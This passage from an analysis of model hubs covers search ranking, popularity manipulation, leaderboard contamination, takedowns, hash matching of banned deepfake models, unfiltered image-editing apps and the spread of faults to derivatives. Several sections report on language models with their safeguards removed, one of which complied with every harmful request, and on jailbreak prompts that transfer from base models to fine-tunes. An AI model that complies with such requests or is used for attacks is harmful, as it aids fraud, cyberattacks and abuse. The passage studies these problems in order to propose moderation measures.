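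Delaying the search listing is the most promising of the three. The lawyer could still share the model with colleagues at once, and the hub would have time to scan the files and ask for the parent model's name. Large laboratories would keep an advantage because they already have an audience, but the delay would set a hobbyist back only a few hours. The hub should use the same checks for everyone. If it required likes or downloads before listing a model, new uploaders would need an audience before their work could appear in search.

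## Ranking and finding models among millions

A model may never be seen even if it appears in search. In June 2026, Hugging Face's Models page gave a total of 2,977,069 models but showed 30 per page and stopped at page 100. Someone browsing without a filter could reach only 3,000 models, about one in a thousand. The hub's sorting and filtering therefore largely determine which derivatives people find.

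### How people look for a model

Users can search Hugging Face for a model by name, or filter its Models page by task, language, licence, size and software. In June 2026, Hugging Face added a filter for models that fit a particular chip. The page sorts results by a "trending" score unless the user chooses another order, such as likes, downloads or date.

Most filters work only if the uploader has supplied the right labels. The Lisbon lawyer's model might suit the firm perfectly, but its first card had no language tag and was titled "results-final-2", so neither the language filter nor a search for "Portuguese law" would have found it.

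Other people skip the Models page and consult a leaderboard, which ranks models by test results, or ask an AI agent. Hugging Face says that coding agents have made tens of millions of requests to the hub, including searches for models.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search and filters | Whether names and labels match | Misses good models with poor labels |
| Trending | Apparently recent activity; the formula seems to be unpublished | Fake accounts can push a model up |
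| Likes | How many accounts clicked a button | Reflects attention more than use |
| Downloads | Requests for certain files, by default over the past 30 days | Counts programs and repeat visits |
| Leaderboard score | Accuracy on a fixed test | Rewards luck and training on the test |
| An agent's suggestion | Whatever the agent's tools look up | May only repeat the download ranking |

### What the popularity signals measure

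Besides the automated requests described earlier, the hub's download figures include repeat downloads by the same user, as Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms. For datasets, however, the hub counts everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Hugging Face counts each file of a GGUF model separately, so someone who copies a whole repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads.

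Lambert and Brand suspect that small models with unusual designs get extra downloads because developers use them in automated tests to stand in for every model of that design. All-time download totals can also fall. In June 2026, a user tracking DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw its total drop from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). Someone replying on behalf of the Hugging Face team called this a known issue.

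A count of distinct users would be more informative than a count of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes one, and Hugging Face sells its largest customers anonymised logs from which they can calculate it themselves, so the hub could probably show the number for every model. This would also make it harder for uploaders to inflate their counts by downloading their own files.

Likes favour new and exciting models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record according to 凤凰网. The hub's most-downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 5,156 after years online. The AI Wire reports that only one model is in the top 25 for both likes and downloads. A firm choosing a model for everyday work might reasonably prefer the download list, but that list favours older models. In *Feature request*, jacek2024 asked for a date filter because models from 2023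 and 2024 dominated both lists.

The trending list gives newer models a chance, but it is easy to manipulate. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained malicious code reached first place. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formulaic patterns, so someone almost certainly created them to promote it. The hub could make this harder by giving less weight to likes from new accounts and keeping a model off the list until its files pass a scan.

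A high download count can also attract more downloads without any cheating. In *Making Your Weights Great*, remyxai describes a publisher whose older model kept getting more downloads than its better successor, even though the old model's page linked to the new one. The publisher concluded that users paid more attention to download counts than to documentation. This is one publisher's experience, but a simple example shows how such a lead could last. Suppose two equally good fine-tunes start with 20 and 10 downloads, and each new user picks one with probability proportional to its downloads so far. However many users arrive, the first model's expected share of total downloads stays at two thirds.

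AI agents could strengthen this effect. Glama's *get_huggingface_models*, a search tool for agents, sorts by downloads by default. HOL's *Model Index* includes downloads and trending status in an automated trust score. If an agent picks the top result and a program then downloads that model every day, the model's lead grows even though nobody has compared it with other models. An agent could choose better than a hurried person by reading 50 model cards and running a short test, but it would need instructions to do so.

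### Whether popular models are the best ones

Kahana and colleagues tested whether users concentrate on a few models because those are the best, or because they can't identify better ones. They looked for "hidden gems", which they defined as models outside the top 1% of their family for downloads, in the top 1% for test performance, and better than every model in the popular group.

The researchers chose four model families and selected 400 fine-tunes and up to 400 adapters from each. For both types, they took the 300 most popular models and 100 others at random. About a quarter of the fine-tunes wouldn't download or run, for example because weights were missing. That left 2,026 models, including adapters. They tested each on 2,500 questions, split equally among science, common sense, general knowledge, Python programming and school mathematics.

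| Family | Mathematics: popular version | Mathematics: best gem | All questions: popular version | All questions: best gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Popularity had not led users to the best models, since better ones existed in every family and for every subject. Documentation would rarely have helped users find them. The best gems for each subject and overall in each of the four families made 24 winners. Nineteen had no performance results on their pages, and three had results only for Southeast Asian languages, which were irrelevant to the tests they won. Another's page described its skill in Fortran, but it was the best in its family at Python.

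The remaining one, the study's most striking example, was the Llama derivative that scored 96.0% in mathematics. Nvidia made it, and its page reported results on the same mathematics test, so a user who searched for that test could have found it. Its popularity still fell far short of its quality, which suggests that better model cards alone won't solve the problem.

The vast majority of models scored more than ten points below the best in their family, so using the official version is a sensible shortcut. The best official Llama model ranked 41st of 617, ahead of 93% of the family. A low-scoring model may still be useful. The tests covered general subjects in English, so an excellent Portuguese legal model could easily have scored badly.

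### How to search without testing everything

Asking 1,000 models all 2,500 questions would require 2.5 million answers. Kahana and colleagues instead treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of coins looks for the best of many slot machines. Each model is a machine, and each question uses one coin.

Their starting point is a method called sequential halving. It asks every model a few questions, drops the worse half, asks the survivors more questions, and repeats this until one model is left. The researchers made two changes:

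1. All models in a round answer the same questions. Otherwise, a mediocre model might survive because it happened to get easy ones.
2. After the first round, only the best 100 models continue, however many there were at the start.

The budget averages 50 questions per model, or 50,000 answers for 1,000 models, a fiftieth of the full test. If the number of models halves after each later round, the published schedule works out like this:

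| Round | Models | Questions per model | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 4 | 25 | 300 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 12 | 600 | 7,200 |

This adds up to 59,700 answers, or 45,600 if each round reuses the previous round's answers, so 50,000 is a fair approximation. Thirty questions are too few to identify the best model, but they are enough to screen out broken ones. A model that gets 75% of questions right will usually answer between 20 and 25 of the thirty correctly, while a broken one might answer only six correctly.

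Over 100 repetitions, the method's choice ranked between 1.6 and 3.6 on average, depending on the family. Ordinary sequential halving with the same budget averaged between 7.7 and 41. The early cut accounted for most of the improvement. Shared questions helped a little at this budget, but not consistently when the average was only ten questions per model.

The search needs one-fiftieth as many answers as testing everything but costs more than half as much, about $202 compared with $375. At the prices and speeds assumed earlier for the safety test, 50,000 answers cost about $4 and 2.5 million cost about $208. Loading 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters adds $167 in either case, and reloading the survivors for later rounds adds about $31 to the search. A hub would save more by loading models faster, or by testing adapters together, since many adapters can share one copy of the base model.

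A model's family can also help predict its score. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used the results of up to 2,934 models on about 21,000 questions. Their program gives each model u a list of numbers m(u) and each question i a list x(i), then predicts the chance of a correct answer:

ẑ(u, i) = σ(m(u) · x(i))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. During training, the program also adds this penalty, in which A(u, v) is 1 if one model derives directly from the other and 0 otherwise:

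½ Σ A(u, v) ‖m(u) − m(v)‖²

The penalty keeps the numbers for related models close together, so when a model has few results, its predictions also draw on results from its parent and children. With as few as ten answers per model, the predictions came close to the best achieved with full results. A hub could use them to decide which models to test first. But the method relies on lineage tags and on children resembling their parents. Hidden gems are exceptions, and Kahana and colleagues found that these models rarely cluster in predictable parts of a family tree. A hub should therefore also test some models predicted to do poorly.

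### Luck and leaked questions

The model with the highest score among hundreds usually owes part of that score to luck. Suppose 50 fine-tunes are exactly as good as the popular model, and for any two of these models, one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the 2,500 questions. The best of the 50 would beat the popular model by about one percentage point on average. In the Qwen 7B family, the best all-round gem was ahead by only 0.8 points, so it may be no better than the popular model. The 12.8-point gain in mathematics in the Llama family is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

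Training on the test questions, known as contamination, is a more serious concern. A fine-tuned model can memorise the answers and get a high score without learning to solve new problems. Its maker may not know it is contaminated, because public collections of training data sometimes include test questions or close copies. Kahana and colleagues used public tests and report no check for contamination. Even an uncontaminated model may be overfitted to a test, for instance if its maker tried 20 training settings and published the version that scored highest on it.

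A hub can guard against both by retesting the finalists on new, unpublished questions. If Nvidia's model had scored 96% on the public test and 85% on equally difficult new questions, users would learn more from the second figure.

### What happened to the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face saw how quickly these problems can spread on its own Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open language models through the same public tests and ranked them in one list. A hobbyist's fine-tune could appear above a company's model. The leaderboard's success attracted many submissions, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* contains 7,059 datasets from the first version alone.

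Merges and contaminated fine-tunes began to crowd the top of the list. Merging takes so little compute that someone could make dozens of merges in an evening and submit the one with the best score. Merging also spread contamination. If one parent had memorised test answers, its merges could inherit part of the advantage, as could merges of those merges, and the people making them might not have known. Hugging Face eventually let users hide merges and flagged models, but this also hid the merges that really were better.

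In mid-2024, a second version of the leaderboard introduced harder tests. Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard*, an unsigned blog post, describes every test in the first version as too easy, contaminated or open to tricks. Kahana and colleagues later used five tests, four of which Hugging Face had dropped, which is another reason to check their results with fresh questions before trusting the exact scores.

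Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. burtenshaw (2025) announced this on the hub, recommended specialist leaderboards for chat, images, reward models and agents, and argued that sharing the work across the community was more sustainable. One developer replied angrily that these leaderboards covered only the big providers and that independent developers could no longer compare their own models with others. The complaint is partly fair, because the old leaderboard, though easy to game, gave unknown developers a way to show that their models were good.

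Large companies have also tuned models for a ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Arena team later said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The team changed its rules and added the downloadable version, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

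Since February 2026, individual test datasets on the hub have been able to host their own leaderboards, which collect results automatically from model repositories (Dominguez, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*). According to Hugging Face, anyone can also submit results for someone else's model. Hobbyists can therefore get their models ranked again without waiting for Hugging Face to run the tests. But an uploader can still run ten tests and report only the best three, so each score needs a label showing who produced it.

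### Changing what search shows by default

A hub could reduce clutter by grouping derivatives under their parents. Hugging Face already offers a version of this, a switch that hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies (*Filter Models page by Base Models only*, 2026). The switch is useful for someone choosing a base model, but if it were on by default, it would hide the Portuguese legal model from the people who need it.

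It would be better to group only the quantized copies under their parent model, with a menu on the parent's page for choosing the right size. If the hub's count of Qwen derivatives includes all 28,531 GGUF conversions, this would shorten the Qwen list by almost a fifth. Fine-tunes would still appear separately, at least when someone filters by task or language. The hub would also need to recognise derivatives without a lineage tag. Otherwise, uploaders who left the parent blank would get more prominent listings than those who named it.

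Hiding undocumented models by default would affect far more uploads, since about a third have no card. It would also hide good models. If search had required relevant test results, it would have hidden 22 of the 24 winners in the study by Kahana and colleagues. A hub should instead rank models lower only for lacking facts that uploaders already know, such as the task, the language and the parent model, and not for lacking tests that they couldn't afford. It should also tell uploaders how to add the missing facts.

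Independent test badges would address that problem more directly, because they would give new accounts something to show other than downloads. The hub could ask each new language model 30 questions, as in the first round of the search method, and test the promising models further. At the earlier prices, this would cost about $155,000 a year for 2,500 uploads a day, nearly all of it for loading the models. The badge should name the test and its date, and should look different from scores that uploaders report themselves.

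Models for small languages need separate treatment. A badge based on English questions would lower a Portuguese model's rank, and some languages have no good test at all. The hub could pay local universities or professional groups to write questions. Until a suitable test exists, a missing badge shouldn't lower a model's rank. The hub could also compare downloads within a language instead of across all models.

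The hub could set aside a few places on each results page for recent models that have passed basic checks. This follows the logic of the first round of the search, where every model gets a small chance before the hub gives more attention to the best. A community tool, *Model Rank*, can filter for models with fewer than 2,000 downloads but many likes per download. That is a good way to find neglected models, but a hub couldn't safely use it for automatic promotion, because a few hundred fake likes would be enough to get a model promoted.

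Archiving dead models would remove them from ordinary search without deleting them. Age is a poor test of whether a model is dead, because many of the most-downloaded models date from 2022. A low download threshold is also unreliable. Lambert and Brand found that a wave of spam derivatives in June 2024 passed their minimum of five downloads. A better rule would be to archive a model only if its files no longer load and nobody has used it for a year. The hub should warn the uploader first and keep the page available by direct link, because users of any models derived from it may still need to trace where those models came from.

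## Taking models down and dealing with copies

Archiving an abandoned model leaves its files available to anyone who has the link. That isn't enough for a model built to commit fraud, so a hub also needs a way to stop people from downloading a model, called a takedown. The hub may delete the repository or only disable access to it, which is easier to reverse.

### From report to appeal

Hugging Face's content policy sets out what people may not upload. The version online in October 2026 is dated April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an archive of companies' terms.

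Suppose a bank discovers the fraud model from the earlier example. An employee can open a menu on the model's page, choose a reason for the report (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describe the problem. The report opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains, so the seller can read it as soon as the moderators can. The bank could email the hub's safety team instead, which would give the seller less warning.

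A moderator then decides whether the model breaks the rules. Clear violations are subject to immediate action, according to the policy text in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The moderator can choose from several measures, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes. The effects and examples in this table are partly interpretation, because the policy hardly explains them:

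| Measure | Likely effect | A case it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the uploader for changes | None until the uploader acts | A merge with the wrong licence |
| Unrank the model | It loses its place in rankings, but the link still works | A model promoted with fake likes |
| Add a "Not for All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning first | Legal adult content |
| Remove or disable access | Nobody can download it from the hub | The fraud model |
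| Restrict interactions | Users can do less on the page | A discussion that has turned abusive |
| Suspend or close the account | The uploader loses access to everything they host | Repeated uploads of banned models |

The list isn't exhaustive, so a moderator could also ask for a gate. For the fraud model, the hub should disable access before writing to the seller.

In milder cases, owners can negotiate with the hub. After someone privately reported pictures in an app's gallery, Hugging Face employee no-mad told the owner in *Illegal or restricted content* that the hub had flagged the app. The owner could still edit it, and the hub would reinstate it once they removed the offending pictures or added safeguards.

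An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email a complaint with evidence and, if that fails, go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no deadline for answering complaints. Copyright disputes have their own procedure, in which the uploader can send a counter-notice and the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. An honest uploader could therefore wait almost three weeks even if the claimant never sues.

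All the listed measures apply to the reported content or its uploader, and none involves searching for copies. If the moderators take only these measures, the copy of the fraud model that has a blank page stays online.

Civitai relies more on automatic checks. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a post on the site, lists image classifiers, celebrity detection, a check for child abuse material, scans of model descriptions and prompts, and millions of user ratings a month. None of these examines a model's weights. They suit Civitai because uploads there typically come with sample pictures, but they would have little to check on an empty Hugging Face page.

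### Why it is hard to judge what a model is for

A moderator can usually see what is wrong with a social media post by reading it, but a model's weights reveal much less. The fraud model and a model that detects fraud could have the same size and shape, and nobody could tell them apart by looking at their weights.

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts because a model both contains content and is an open-ended tool. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data, and a user who enters the start of a memorised passage may get the rest. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. If anyone can easily extract illegal material from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting the material.

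Other content is harder to anticipate. A model might reveal something private by combining facts from several websites into a biography that appears nowhere in its training data. The hub often can't see the training data, and even if it could, it might not predict what the model would put together.

The same model can serve opposite purposes. GPT-4chan, a model trained on 4chan posts, could help researchers study hate speech or help someone flood a forum with it. Its maker, Yannic Kilcher, used it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan.

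A moderator could judge a model by the use its uploader intended, by how people have actually used it, or by everything it could be used for. Gorwa and Veale liken these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. For the fraud model, a moderator can easily establish intent if the page advertises it to fraudsters, but can't establish it from a blank page. People use the model outside the hub, so the hub depends on someone like the bank for evidence of actual use. Judging by potential use requires no evidence of intent or actual use, but nearly any capable language model can write a convincing fake bank message, so applying this standard strictly would remove nearly all of them from the hub.

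When Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with stronger warnings and without the browser demo. Staff later blocked it completely. That August, the company published a policy that set rules for comments but only invited discussion about models. In June 2023, it put both under the same rules. Hugging Face says it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

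GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy puts more weight on presentation. It bans projects that encourage or even suggest making sexual images of people without their consent, and moderators look at how a project is configured and marketed. This approach makes sense for a model hub too, because a model's name, sample pictures or advertisements on other sites can show a purpose that isn't clear from its weights. It works less well when uploaders deliberately leave the model's page empty.

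### Banned models that came back under other names

In May 2025, Civitai removed all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) attributed the ban to a demand from payment partners and also cited new laws. The ban covered both private individuals and celebrities, and applied to harmless images as well as sexual ones. It included fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai had previously tried making such content harder to find and barring it from earning money, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

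In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) reported almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of the 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% depicted women, and many pages indicated that the model was for sexual images.

Civitai left the models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. Users organised on Discord to save copies, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more than 5,000 were there by July. Many had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages didn't say whom they depicted.

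The archivists had built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its name, its old address or its file hash. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had collected all three for the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000. They gave their list to the 404 Media reporter, who entered it on the archivists' site and followed the links to the copies. The 5,000 are therefore about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and there may have been others that the site didn't list.

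The archivists acted deliberately, but missing documentation on the hub helped them. A page called "Test model" attracts no attention among hundreds of thousands of models without a card. The archive site offered a catalogue with names and sample pictures, so users had better records of these files there than on Hugging Face's own pages. Hugging Face's moderators could have searched the same site.

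The number of models explains only part of the delay. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, so finding one model could have led moderators to many more. One model, made for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been online for almost five months. Hugging Face told the publication that its team was always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report it. After the journalists sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and left the accounts open.

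Hugging Face might reasonably want to review these models individually, because it bans sexual content made without consent but doesn't explicitly ban models of real people. Two of the 5,000 models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want to use them to mock him. However, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the policy also addresses consent to how people's identities are represented. Most of the models depicted female celebrities, and the models' pages showed no sign of consent.

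### What a file hash can match

Civitai identifies each file with a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number calculated from the file's contents. Renaming the file or uploading it from another account doesn't change the hash. Among 100 million different files, the chance that any two share a hash by accident is below one in 10⁶⁰.

A hub could therefore recognise exact copies using almost no storage or computing time. Hashes for 50,000 deleted models take up 1.6 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash an 80-megabyte adapter in about a second. If Hugging Face had held the Zurich list in May 2025, it could have sent every matching upload to a moderator within moments.

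Hashes cannot identify altered copies of a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, and the new hash does not show that the two files are nearly identical. People often alter files for innocent reasons, such as saving them in another format.

| What someone does with a banned model | Does the file hash match? | Could a weight comparison find it? |
|---|---|---|
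| Uploads it under a new name | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a note stored inside the file | No | Yes |
| Quantizes it | No | Usually |
| Merges it with other models | No | Sometimes |
| Trains a new model on the same photographs | No | Probably not |

A hub could solve the second case by hashing only the weights and ignoring notes, and could use the weight tests described earlier for the next two. No comparison of files will reliably catch a newly trained model. Hawkins and colleagues found that making an adapter of a person can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes, so even perfect matching wouldn't keep such models off a hub for long. Matching would still force people to retrain each model, whereas the archivists could move thousands in batches.

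Some companies already match models this way. According to Thorn (2025), a child-safety organisation, Civitai keeps a database of hashes to stop people re-uploading models it removed for breaking its child-safety rules, and Invoke blocks models on a list that Thorn maintains. These are the companies' own accounts. Matching against a list also misses harmful models when they first appear, and Civitai reported finding 183 models optimised for producing child abuse images among those it already hosted.

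Hubs should share lists of banned hashes with one another but not publish them. The archive site accepted a hash as a search term, so anyone could have used a public list to find the banned files there.

### Apps that edit photographs

People can also use a model without downloading it, through apps that Hugging Face calls Spaces. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics published an audit of these apps, which are easy to confuse with the models. The hub can't see what a downloaded model produces on someone else's computer, but if a Space runs on the hub's computers, the hub could check a picture before the user gets it.

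For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They used a language model to check the source code of the apps that produced images or video for any moderation added by the app's author. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. The audit covered only popular apps, so it doesn't give a rate for all Spaces. It could also have missed filters that run in an outside service.

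The missing filters would matter less if the models refused to undress people. The researchers therefore prompted nine models behind prominent image-editing apps to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

The researchers then put up their own image-editing apps to find out what people ask for. The apps logged requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and about 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

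Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their apps for sexual content. It could also be too high, because users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers recorded nothing that would show how many people were involved. It was often unclear whether the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share were half as large, a public image editor without a filter would be hard to defend.

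The users who sent these requests meant to do harm, or at least didn't care. The hub's size made it easier for them, since staff can't inspect 1.5 million Spaces by hand. Missing provenance played little part, because the code was open to inspection and the researchers could identify which models the apps used. Many app authors probably never thought about abuse, so asking each one to add a filter would be slow. The hub could instead supply a filter and turn it on by default for every image app it runs.

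Hugging Face does sometimes ask for safeguards. After several reports about an app, no-mad requested them in another notice and told the owner that they were responsible for keeping their service within the law, even if they couldn't control its users. In August 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests apps and finds those able to produce such images. This would let the hub act before anyone complains. Because an ordinary photo editor may also fail the test, the hub should treat a failure as a reason to require a filter, not as proof of the author's intent.

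### One removal among thousands of similar models

Filters of this kind can't help with downloaded language models whose makers have removed the safeguards. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In early October, the hub took down one whose page described it as a tool for cyberattacks. The uploader's other models without safeguards stayed online, as did other people's models advertised for the same purpose.

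Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed that model. The obvious reason is the model's stated purpose, since the policy bans content designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but that would apply to several of the others too. Perhaps someone reported only that model, and nobody looked for more like it.

Critics object to the scale of distribution. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the results to everyone is different. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in which an open model with several derivatives without safeguards on the hub wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed.

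Defenders reply that a model without safeguards only answers questions, and that the user decides what to do with the answers. Security staff often need answers that a cautious model won't give. Hugging Face's own team had this problem when closed models refused to help analyse the code used in the break-in. Companies also hire specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses, so even an "offensive" model can have a lawful use. Safety researchers need such models for comparison, as Han and Takahashi did in their audit of fine-tunes.

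Both sides have a point, and the strength of each argument depends on how much the hub adds to what an attacker could do anyway. It may add very little for a skilled group, but a ready-made download makes a real difference to someone who couldn't remove the safeguards alone. Nobody seems to have measured how many downloads go to each kind of user.

The people who uploaded these 6,500 models labelled them honestly, and a moderator who spent five minutes on each page could read them all in about 14 weeks, so missing provenance and volume explain little of this case. The hub lacks a rule that it applies to every model. It could, for example, remove models that their makers advertise for attacks on other people's systems, and keep those that only disclose the missing safeguards, with a warning and without promotion in search.

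An uploader could get around this rule by deleting a sentence from the model card without changing the weights. The rule would still make attack tools harder to find for people who search by purpose. Deleting everything with the tag would be worse, because uploaders would soon stop using the tag and the hub would lose its easiest way to find these models.

### What should happen to a removed model's descendants

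A hub that takes down a model must also decide what to do with models that other people have built from it. Civitai faced a similar decision in July 2025, when Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of several of its models. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site stopped running 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives of those models in its own image generator, but still let people download them. It also removed nearly 6,000 explicit images. Derivatives of older Stable Diffusion models, which the new terms didn't cover, stayed as they were.

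Civitai could do this only because it knew which base model each derivative came from. Its decision also avoided deleting hundreds of people's work over a change they hadn't caused. But if the base model had been unlawful to host, leaving the derivatives available for download would have made little sense.

The right treatment of descendants depends on why the hub removed the parent and on how much of the problem they inherited:

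| Reason for removing the parent | Exact and quantized copies | Fine-tunes and merges | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal material can be extracted from it | Disable at once | Disable until a test shows that the material is gone | Check separately, since they don't contain the parent's weights |
| Its maker built it for fraud | Remove | Review the purpose and behaviour of each one | Review |
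| It breaks someone's licence or copyright | Treat like the parent | Ask whether the claim covers them | Ask whether the claim covers them |
| The uploader no longer wants to host it | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The last row follows from the hub's terms. Anyone who publishes a model openly on Hugging Face gives all other users a perpetual and irrevocable right to use it and build on it, according to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*. The uploader can later delete their own copy but can't normally recall everyone else's.

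The second row can produce hard cases. Suppose a security researcher fine-tunes the fraud model to recognise fraudulent messages. The new purpose is good, but the model might still write such messages if asked. A moderator could test for that and ask the researcher either to start again from a clean parent or to limit access.

Deleting every descendant automatically would be simpler but too crude. In the Granite family described earlier, 128 models descend from two fine-tunes, so at least one of them has 64 or more descendants. A mistaken report about that fine-tune could lead the hub to remove dozens of models whose uploaders had done nothing wrong. Automatic deletion would also mainly affect uploaders who had named their parent model, while undeclared descendants stayed online. Before disabling anything, the hub should compare weights to look for undeclared descendants and treat them the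 same way as declared ones.

### The cost of removing the wrong model

Automatic removal is risky even when a model has no descendants, because most uploads follow the rules. Suppose five of a day's 2,500 uploads break the rules, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag four or five models that break the rules and about 25 that don't. If the hub removed them all automatically, it would wrongly take down more than 9,000 models a year.

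If a person spent 20 minutes on each flagged model instead, the work would take about 70 hours a week, or nearly two full-time reviewers. That is a small burden compared with the harm wrongful removals do to uploaders and users. A wrongly removed model may be part of someone's thesis or the only good one for a small language. Suspending the account is worse because it cuts the uploader off from all their models.

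Delay also does harm, and to different people. If a model generates sexual images of a real person, that person can't undo the images users make while the hub deliberates. In such cases the hub should disable the files first and hear the uploader's case afterwards, within a fixed number of days. If a model's only problem is an unclear purpose, a moderator can safely ask the uploader about it before disabling anything.

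In either case, disabling the page is usually better than deleting it, because the hub can restore the page with its history if the takedown was a mistake. The hub would also have to remove the file's hash from its list of banned files, or the uploader's next attempt to publish the same model would fail.

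## Warning users when a parent model proves faulty or disappears

Disabling a model's page stops new downloads, but it doesn't warn people who already have the files or people who use a derivative and have never visited the parent's page. If someone discovers a serious fault in the model the Lisbon lawyer fine-tuned, the lawyer knows the model's name, but the law firms that use the fine-tune may not, and the hub probably has no list of those firms.

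### Four events and the people they affect

| What happens to the parent | Who most needs to know | What Hugging Face's tools allow now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a security flaw or bad behaviour | Uploaders and users of all its descendants | Anyone can post a comment on each declared descendant's page, unless the owner has turned comments off |
| Its training data turns out to include illegal material | The same people, and companies that host copies | The hub can disable the parent and look up its declared descendants |
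| Its developer publishes a corrected version | Uploaders, who may have to redo their derivatives | The developer can link to the new version from the old page |
| Its owner deletes or renames it | Anyone whose software loads it by name | The hub redirects requests for renamed models, and users can subscribe to alerts |

The alerts are webhooks, automatic messages to a subscriber's server. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, anyone can watch any repository for new files, deletion or a move, and each webhook can send up to 1,000 alerts a day. This works well for a company that depends on ten models. But a corrected spelling mistake and an urgent safety fix both arrive as updates, so someone still has to read each change. A person whose model is a great-grandchild of the faulty one would have to identify and watch all of their model's ancestors.

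A model's page links to a corrected version only if somebody adds the link. In 2024, davanstrien proposed adding one to an older Mistral model's page on behalf of Hugging Face, in *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*, and the change was accepted. But users of that model's fine-tunes may never look at that page.

### Which weaknesses pass down

Warning users of a faulty model's descendants makes sense only if those models may share the fault. There is direct evidence that they often share a vulnerability to attack prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

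This comparison doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds, and a particular fine-tune may resist it. A warning should therefore say only that descendants may be affected.

Ogawa and colleagues add that weaknesses pass from parent to child but not back, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. Anyone who finds a fault in a fine-tune should still test its parent. If the parent has the same fault, its other descendants need a warning too. If it doesn't, the fault probably began with the fine-tune, and the hub can limit the warning to models built from it.

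Tainted training data is harder to deal with, because correcting the data doesn't correct models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford researchers had identified over 3,200 suspected child abuse images in LAION, an index of online pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew the index and released a cleaned version eight months later. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researcher David Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

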